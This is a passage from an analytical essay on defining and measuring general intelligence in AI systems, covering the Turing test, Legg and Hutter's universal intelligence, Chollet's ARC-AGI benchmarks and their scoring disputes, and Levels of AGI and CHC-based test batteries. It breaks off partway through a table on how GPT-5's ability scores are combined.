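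Nobody could build this table, because there is not enough matter to store a reply to every possible opening message. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters. Even with only 26 letters and a space, that allows 27³⁰⁰, or about 10⁴²⁹, different full-length messages, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A smaller table of likely remarks might be feasible, but an interrogator could defeat it by hitting random keys, which was one of the more successful strategies in their experiment.

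The philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing by pointing to the size of the table. As McDermott reports, they argue that Turing never meant to define thinking. On their reading, he claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the game thinks, and the table is too large to exist in the actual world. If they are right, Block has refuted a definition of intelligence that Turing did not hold, and the game can still provide evidence of thought.

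McDermott's own argument doesn't rely on the table's size. He imagines a computer model of a human mind and an automatic procedure that converts it into a table with the same replies. If we would credit the original model with intelligence, he argues, we should credit the table too, because it is an optimised version of the same program. His argument requires that such a model is possible. Someone who shares Block's intuition can also reply that the conversion destroys the intelligence, so McDermott's case leaves the question open, which is all he claims. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows it lacks intelligence.

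Block's argument works against defining intelligence by conversation, but it is much weaker against using conversation as evidence of intelligence. To use it as evidence, we need to know which real machines can pass the test and why. In practice, a machine could pass mainly because it has the right manner, and Jones and Bergen's results bear directly on that concern.

### What the persona prompt shows about the construct

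GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% when only the prompt changed. GPT-4o, which can write essays and computer programs, did about as well as ELIZA, which can do neither. These results would be very surprising if the win rate mainly measured intelligence.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt does not undermine the pass. Every machine needs instructions, and a language model without any would fail simply by admitting that it was an AI. Developers could also train the behaviour the prompt produces into a model. *HAL* (2026) moves towards this by using a language model to extract, from 557 of Jones and Bergen's games, the cues that distinguish people from machines.

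Still, working out what will seem human is one of the harder parts of the task, and the researchers who wrote the persona prompt did that for the model, so part of the credit belongs to them. According to Bergen in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that would take. A tester who cares about general ability should want to measure both abilities.

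Jones and Bergen also reject the idea that slang and lower-case typing explain the whole result. To pass, a machine has to seem more human than about half the people it competes with, and they think such tricks alone cannot achieve that. ELIZA's low scores partly support this view, because a machine that cannot follow the conversation usually loses. But the human witnesses had no persona to play, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act as an introverted 19-year-old.

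The judges' reasons suggest that social style counted for more than competence, and that competence could even count against a witness. Verdicts that cited a lack of knowledge as a sign of humanity were among the most accurate. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly a measure of "humanlikeness". Humanlikeness is worth measuring because a machine that can pass for a person can be used for fraud. But it is a different construct from general intelligence, since a machine that far exceeds people at arithmetic has to hide that ability to pass.

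Turing knew that a machine might fail the test because it thinks very differently from a person. He called this a very strong objection, but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine could play the game well. He thought passing was enough to show intelligence, but not necessary for it. The claim that passing is enough is most plausible if interrogators use their freedom to question the machine on many subjects. In 88% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators did not test knowledge or reasoning.

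## Learning something new: universal intelligence and the ARC-AGI tests

Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, so a machine could pass because of its conversational style. Other tests use no interrogator and measure how well a system learns to handle unfamiliar situations. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), contrast such "dynamic" tests with ordinary IQ tests, which measure what a person knows and can solve at the time of the test. IQ tests may therefore underrate a quick learner with little schooling. Psychologists had made little use of dynamic tests, partly because they take a lot of the tester's time and leave more room for bias. Legg and Hutter thought a computer could do the tester's job when the subject is a machine.

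### A score over every possible environment

Hutter and Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier, looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The reward replaces instructions, because a tester cannot assume every agent understands language.

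The formal version is a sum:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*), over all environments *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
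- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this justification. Occam's razor is about which hypothesis to believe, so Legg and Hutter need a further argument to show that success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complicated one.

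Nobody can compute the score exactly, because the set of environments is infinite and, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes, complexity is incomputable. To prove that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those keep running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs eventually stop.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid this problem by sampling. If a computer writes programs by flipping a coin for each bit, a particular 5-bit program has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing, which is the weight the formula gives an environment of complexity 5. The tester can therefore run the agent in a large random sample of such programs and take the plain average of its rewards, without calculating any complexities. The result is only approximate, because the tester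 has to cut off programs that run too long, and an environment that several programs simulate counts more than once. Legg and Veness also admit that the scores depend on the programming language, and they tried only one.

### The programming language can decide who wins

A small example shows how much the language can matter. Suppose that there are only three environments and two agents.

| | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
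|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Environment 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| Environment 3 | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 0.25. Agent B scores 1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.16, so it loses even though it succeeds in two of the three environments. If we swap the complexities of the first and third environments but keep the agents and their rewards the same, B wins, because A's score falls to about 0.03 and B's rises to 0.375.

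Such a swap can happen because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One language may have a single command for something that takes a page of code in another. The language is set by the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer on which all the programs run. Switching machines changes each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. A few hundred bits hardly matter when compressing a large file, but in the formula for universal intelligence every bit doubles or halves a weight. The three extra bits in the example cut the weight of A's only success to an eighth.

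Jan Leike and Hutter examined how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They used AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter to have the highest possible universal intelligence by construction. If the measure uses a different reference machine from AIXI's own, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any agent that a computer could run, even one that presses the same button forever, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the score is relative to the machine, and that this undermines existing claims that AIXI is optimal.

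The machines in such a proof are chosen to cause trouble, and two sensible programming languages might well rank real agents in much the same order, but the definition doesn't guarantee it. Theorists have long looked for a "natural" reference machine without agreeing on one. In the earlier example with four tasks and two systems, the winner depended on the weight of the fourth task. Universal intelligence covers every possible task, but somebody still has to set the weights by choosing a programming language.

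### Chollet's objection that skill can be bought

Legg and Hutter remark that dealing with a difficult problem at once takes experience rather than intelligence, and that solving it in the very long run may take little more than trying everything. Their formula, however, has no term for what an agent already knows when the test begins. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet made that omission his main objection to AI testing in general. With enough training data or hand-written knowledge, a developer can bring a program to almost any level of skill at a given task, and the score then reflects what the developer supplied. Programs that beat the best human Go players, for instance, can do nothing else. Chollet calls intelligence a process and skill "the output of that process" (quoted in *On a measure of intelligence*, 2024).

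He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not ready for. Stripped of its details, his formula is an average over many tasks of this ratio:

skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts, whether from evolution or a programmer. Experience is the information it receives about the task while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test differs from what that experience covered. If two programs reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million, they would get the same score on a test of skill. Chollet's ratio gives the first program a far higher score, because the second has much more experience in the denominator and a lower generalisation difficulty in the numerator, since few positions are still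 new to it.

Chollet also averages over a different set of tasks than Legg and Hutter do. They wanted a definition that made no reference to people, whereas he wants to measure human-like general intelligence and so limits the scope to tasks that people can learn. This avoids the arbitrary reference machine but makes humans the standard. *On a measure of intelligence* doubts that everything we mean by the word reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence.

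Chollet's ratio is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's sum, because he defines its parts using the same theory of program length. Nobody knows how many bits of relevant knowledge a large language model has when it starts a puzzle. His practical test tries to hold priors and experience fixed instead of measuring them.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair made up of an input and its output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new input. In one public puzzle, the inputs are black grids with green lines. In the outputs, every black area that a green line encloses has turned yellow, while areas inside shapes with a gap stay black. The solver needs the idea of inside and outside, but no words, numbers or facts about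 the world.

Chollet tried to control priors by basing the puzzles only on "core knowledge", the basic grasp of objects, geometry and the like that people have without schooling. He limited experience by giving only a handful of examples and making every puzzle different, so that a program could not prepare by memorising answers. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests and contests.

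The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force, searching through combinations of operations that its author had written by hand. Language models that answered straight away did poorly for years, even as they grew larger. Scores rose in 2024. The best contest entry, a program that kept training during the test, reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, made rapid progress. The foundation regards the test as the only benchmark at the time that detected the arrival of reasoning models.

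ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids, but solvers had to reason in several steps, apply rules in sequence and interpret shapes as symbols. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles to check that each was solvable. They took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, ten times as long as before. The best of 1,455 teams that year solved 24%.

It did not last either. The blogger Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by mid-2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both versions at little cost. In that year's contest, which requires programs to run offline, four teams passed the 85% the foundation had set for its grand prize. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

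Some of this progress may be skill gained through heavy training, as Chollet described. Although every puzzle is unique, a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar ones, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. The model then has to generalise much less when it takes the real test. The foundation believes that this has happened with leading models, by design or by accident. Its evidence is a line in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had received grids of digits and a prompt that did not mention ARC. The model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those digits. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much of its score came from that familiarity.

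Chen's contest program is a narrow system by the definition used here, because a team built it to solve these puzzles. Much simpler programs can also solve some of them. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network, only a search guided by hand-written core knowledge, that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of computing each. A high score is therefore evidence of general ability only if nobody prepared the system for the test, and an outsider can seldom verify that for a commercial model.

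*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written in response to o3's results, objects that every puzzle has one correct answer and requires the solver to find the simplest rule that fits. Many real problems have neither feature. The list of core knowledge also omits logical operations such as AND and OR, which several puzzles need. Chollet himself had written that the benchmark was no "acid test" for AGI.

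### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls it the first major change of format since 2019. Its puzzles are 135 small video games, which the foundation calls environments. Of these, 25 are public and the rest are secret. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo key and the ability to select a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A system has to explore, build a model of how the game works, decide what to aim for and plan how to get there. The earlier versions provided all the evidence at the start and tested only the ability to build a model from it.

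To make preparation less useful, the foundation gave the secret games different mechanics from the public ones and made them harder. ARC-AGI-3 also has more than four secret games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every secret one.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises the foundation's study of 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth move that one key rotates a container and by its sixth that another pours paint. But it never worked out that it had to line up the container and then pour to copy the picture in the corner. Both models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted moves following the wrong rules.

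### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 does not count solved games. It compares the number of actions that a system takes with the number that people take, level by level:

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

Here *a* is the number of actions the system takes on a level and *h* is the human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 100 scores 1%, and one that needs 20 scores 25%. The foundation squares the ratio because it thought half marks were too generous for a system that took twice as many actions. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from outweighing results on the others. (The paper *ARC-AGI-3* prints the formula with the square outside the limit, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.) A system scores zero on any level it does not finish.

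The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, since the early levels are close to a tutorial. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the system finished. If a system finishes three of five levels, matching the baseline on the first two and taking twice as many actions on the third, its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%. The final score is the plain average over all games.

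The score depends on how many actions a system takes as well as which levels it finishes, so it isn't the share of games solved. Alberto misreads it this way, taking GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% to mean that the model solves fewer than one game in ten. A system that finished every level of every game with 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would also score about 7.7%. A system can also score a few per cent from tutorial levels alone, without finishing a single game.

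Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can compute for any length of time between moves, and the score doesn't account for its training data. The foundation calls this an "opinionated decision" and argues that fewer moves also mean less data about the game and less risk. But Chollet's definition divides by all of a system's prior knowledge, while the ARC-AGI-3 score divides only by the system's actions after the game starts. A model trained on a million similar games would therefore look like an efficient learner even if its performance came from that training, the same problem that made Chollet distrust tests of skill.

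### What "humans solve 100%" means

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game at a centre in San Francisco. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first encounter. Games that failed went back to the developer. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how the foundation selected the games, and does not mean that a typical person solves them all.

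The baseline *h* is the number of actions taken by the person just past the middle of those who finished the level, for example the third-best of four or five. An average person will usually score well below 100%. In a five-level game, for example, four of ten testers might match the baseline on every level, two might finish with one and a half times as many actions, and four might match the baseline but give up after level 3. The three groups would score 100%, 44% and 40%, for an average of about 65% across all ten testers. It would then be true both that "humans solve 100%" of the game and that "the average human scores 65%" on it. Alberto writes that people reliably score above 90% but gives no source, and the selection rule does not ensure that they do.

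The foundation also changed the human baseline shortly after the release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the foundation at first compared machines with the second-best of the ten testers and gave no credit for beating that person. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then had the best machine score, 0.37%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. The April revision of the foundation's paper uses the easier baseline and the limit of 1.15, and lists Opus 4.6 first at 0.50% and Gemini second at 0.40%. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. Easier rules cannot lower a score, so something else must also have changed, and the foundation may have run the models again. All the models failed, the differences between their scores mean little at this level, and their order depended on details of the scoring.

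### Two scores for the same model

Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 on 3 September 2026, less than six months after the test's release. The foundation published a second score of 99.9% for the model on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two runs used different harnesses, which handled the model's memory differently.

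A language model retains nothing from one request to the next unless the harness includes the earlier material. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model can pass on notes it writes, but the rest of its reasoning is lost after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI offers its customers. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the older parts of long conversations, a process called compaction.

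| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Thinking harder on each move makes a large difference with the Standard harness but almost none with the adapter. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. A model that hardly reasons has little hidden reasoning to keep, so most of the adapter's benefit probably comes from a fuller record of the game. The best run with the adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best run with the Standard harness, or very roughly $340 and $475 per game.

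The dispute had started with the previous model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, scored 7.8% in the foundation's test, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%. OpenAI replied that its model reached 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a further complaint that the foundation had used an older OpenAI interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's already had. If so, the supposedly neutral test had favoured Anthropic.

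The foundation's early trials gave it good reason to be wary of harnesses. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built around some of the public games. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness, so the researchers had in effect solved the first game for the model. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* therefore ruled out harnesses for official scores, arguing that a real AGI should not need special help with a new task.

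Retained memory is a different kind of help. Chollet replied to OpenAI that a harness is unfair if it was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of it, but that general settings open to every customer are fair, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. That seems right. A feature that keeps a record of earlier moves contains no hints about the secret games. People who play the games also remember what they were thinking one move ago, so in that respect the adapter brings the model's conditions closer to theirs. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers cannot use the adapter, which matters for a race between companies but much less for measuring what Astra can do.

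The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface, while the 99.9% figure shows what Astra can do as a customer would run it. A widely shared comparison was misleading because it put Astra's 99.9% with the adapter beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With retained memory for both, it rose from 38.3%, by OpenAI's own measurement, to 99.9%. Constantin adds that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch.

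Later models show the same split. The figures for the last three models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Foundation's common set-up | Company's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
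| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the common set-up, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the only perfect score among models run with their makers' settings. Faisal gives no figure for Fable 5.2 with its maker's settings, so the two can be compared only on the common set-up. Tufa Labs won the contest for ARC-AGI-3 programs with 72.56%, but nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

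Astra's play suggests that its score did not come only from memory. The foundation found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the state of play. Opus 4.7 had failed at this step of combining observations into a working model. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The foundation cannot tell whether OpenAI, or any other company, trained its models on large numbers of similar games, as it suspects developers did with the earlier puzzles. Keeping the games secret rules out memorised solutions, but not long practice at working out small grid games.

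### A test that keeps changing

An obvious complaint about the series is that the foundation releases a harder version every time machines catch up. A sceptic about AI can then always point to the newest test, and a company whose model has saturated the last one can fairly ask what result would ever count. The press coverage invited this complaint. In the spring of 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that ARC-AGI-3 would warn of true AGI, and Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards it. Scores did rise rapidly within months. In September, when OpenAI was presenting Astra as the start of the AGI era, the foundation said that saturating the benchmark was not proof of AGI.

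The foundation replies that it never intended any single version to show that AI had reached AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says the series measures the "residual gap" between that ability and current AI. The gap changes as AI improves, so the test has to change with it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, likewise describes each new version as a response to weaknesses exposed by progress on the previous one. Chollet's two statements are also compatible, since a result can be real progress towards a goal without reaching it.

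This defence is reasonable, but a test that looks for whatever machines still cannot do can only show that AGI has not arrived. It does this by finding tasks that ordinary people find easy and the best systems do not. A perfect score may mean that the gap has closed, or only that the designers have not yet thought of the next task. The best evidence for AGI would then be repeated failure to design a new version, and somebody would have to decide how many failures are enough.

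*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that Chollet's approach risks tying AGI so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark measures aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. The foundation accepts part of this criticism. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the foundation's caveat that the games are closed worlds with definite mechanisms and goals and lack much of the complexity of real life. "Any skill a human can" acquire includes comforting a child and running a shop, but ARC-AGI scores don't measure how well a machine would learn either.

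According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027 and intends it to measure an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas as well as the use of known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. Until now, the foundation has chosen tasks for the series that untrained members of the public could do. If few of them can do the inventing that ARC-AGI-4 requires, the foundation will have to compare machines with inventors instead, and the test will no longer measure how far machines are from an ordinary person.

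## Comparison with people: performance levels and cognitive test batteries

ARC-AGI tests one kind of ability, working out the rules of small puzzles and games. Other researchers list many human mental abilities and compare a machine with people on each one. The same machine can look expert or mediocre depending on which people they choose for the comparison.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, compare machines with adults who have the skill in question. The eight researchers, all at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine earlier formulations of AGI and related ideas, including the Turing test. They concluded that a definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, should not require physical tasks, and should not depend on whether anyone has put the system to use. Their scale rates narrow and general systems separately:

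| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
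| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. The tasks must include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, Morris and her colleagues judged the leading language models competent at short essays and simple programs, but only emerging at most other tasks, including maths and getting facts right. They therefore classed the models as "Emerging AGI". They called all their placements approximate because nobody had built a standard benchmark for the levels.

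People who disagree about whether a model "is AGI" may agree about what it can do but define AGI by different levels of performance. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models already were AGI, because generality was the property that mattered. Morris and her colleagues place that definition at the Emerging level of their graded scale. They match Shane Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, with the Competent level, and OpenAI's economic definition with the Virtuoso level.

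### Who counts as skilled

For levels above Emerging, percentiles are based only on adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a machine's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction can greatly change a machine's level. Suppose that 1% of British adults can translate from Finnish and that a machine translates better than 30% of them. The machine is at the 30th percentile of people with the skill, which is below Competent, but at about the 99th percentile of all British adults (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 99.3%), which would count as Virtuoso.

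Comparing a machine with skilled people seems right for any single task, because translating better than people who don't know the language is no achievement. But the comparison group changes with the task, from people with medical skill for medical questions to people with legal skill for legal questions. A machine at the 50th percentile on most such tasks would have a breadth of skill that no person has, so "Competent AGI" is a more demanding level than its name suggests.

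Morris and colleagues did not set an exact share of tasks that a system must pass. They expected it to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent yet inconsistent from task to task. As with ARC-AGI, showing that a system has fallen short is easier than showing that it has succeeded, because nobody can list every task a general intelligence could do. Morris and colleagues therefore proposed a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. If a system passed most of the tasks, including the new ones, they would assume that any remaining failures were too unusual to matter in practice.

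### More than two degrees of generality

The scale has five levels of performance but only two of breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call it a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. The scale classes both AlphaGo and a self-driving car as narrow, although AlphaGo only plays Go and the car has to steer, plan a route and avoid obstacles. To predict how a system will affect the world, a forecaster needs to know roughly how general it is.

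Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose six grades of generality instead:

- G.0: the system cannot perform a task in any domain.
- G.1: it masters one specific task.
- G.2: it masters a set of closely related tasks.
- G.3: it works across domains that draw on different cognitive abilities.
- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do all human cognitive tasks.

They put AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. They also put Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at G.3, although they rate it above ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy, effect on the world, and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. The grades correctly separate AlphaGo from the car, but they do not replace a measure of performance.

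The upper grades are also hard to apply. To tell G.3 from G.4, a tester has to list the domains of human thought and count how many a system has mastered. The count depends on whether, for example, tax law and criminal law are one domain or two. The original scale has the same problem with "most cognitive tasks". Both frameworks need a list of abilities that doesn't just reflect the tester's tastes, and the psychology of human intelligence is one possible source.

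### A test battery for the well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take their list from psychology. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of it. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The standard is explicitly not the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults, so it is narrower than that of Morris and colleagues. This definition, too, excludes physical skills.

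The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Over more than a century, psychologists have given large numbers of people many mental tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups the tests on which the same people tend to do well. The groups form a hierarchy. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of unrelated items, are at the bottom. These belong to broad abilities, such as reasoning or visual processing. A general factor at the top reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

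Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total score. The table shows one example task for each ability and the two models' scores out of 10.

| Ability | Example task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
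| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
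| Speed | Find the largest of several numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, 13 of them in mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. Another 10 came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the version tested could do neither. GPT-5 still scored zero on several smaller items, including avoiding made-up facts (worth 4 points), rhythm and judging music.

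The framework is a list of tasks to be graded by hand, with no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this form because a system can do well on a particular dataset without having the ability the dataset was meant to test. Graders can use the best tests available at the time and reword questions to catch a model that has trained on the originals. However, two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and say that people can judge whether a grader's decisions are reasonable. That is a weaker safeguard than checking how closely independent graders agree, as the driving test examiners did when two sat in the same car.

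The Hendrycks and colleagues website gives scores only for GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5's score of 57% is therefore a poor guide to what systems could do by late 2026, though anyone could grade a newer model in the same way.

### The zero for long-term memory

Hendrycks and colleagues define long-term memory storage as the ability to keep new information from recent experience. For example, a well-educated adult who reads a draft of a friend's novel can usually say the next day how it ended. They gave GPT-5 no points for linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of stories and events, or recalling things word for word. They describe this as a form of "amnesia", because a model has to relearn the context in every new interaction.

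People who use these models every day may find a zero surprising. A model can answer questions about a document from yesterday if someone puts the document back into its context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. It can also search a database of earlier conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness and appears more general than it is. They discuss two in detail:

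1. Developers use very long context windows in place of long-term storage. A model can then take in a whole collection of program files, but at a high cost, and the method fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.
2. Developers add a search tool to reduce the number of made-up facts. The search hides the model's unreliable access to what it learned in training, and also its lack of a private memory that it can keep updating.

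The objection about long tasks is more convincing because it can be tested. If a context window is a poor substitute for memory, a model that relies on one should do worse as a project continues from hours into weeks. A tester could measure that decline without first deciding which mechanisms count as memory.

It is much harder to draw a general line between an ability and a workaround. Modern models often write out their reasoning step by step before answering, which uses their strength in language to make up for a weakness in logic. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which can switch on this kind of reasoning, and did not list the reasoning as a contortion. People also use diaries and shopping lists to make up for the limits of their memory. If a method is excluded for being inefficient, the exclusion should end when the method becomes cheap, so the zero would partly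 reflect the price of computing in 2025.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Morris and colleagues about what a definition is for. Morris and colleagues would ignore how a system gets its result, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether it has the underlying abilities that people have. They distrust tasks that a system can complete by compensating for abilities it lacks. An employer who only needs the work done would side with Morris and colleagues, but a researcher who wants to predict where a system will fail next has more reason to want separate scores for each ability.

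### Averages and bottlenecks

GPT-5's profile is a clear example of a jagged one, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. The total of 57% comes from adding the ten scores, which is the same as taking their average with equal weights. Other ways of combining the same ten numbers give very different results:

| Rule | GPT-5's total |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 57% |
| Double weight on knowledge, literacy and mathematics | 66% |
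| Double weight on the three memory abilities | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0% |

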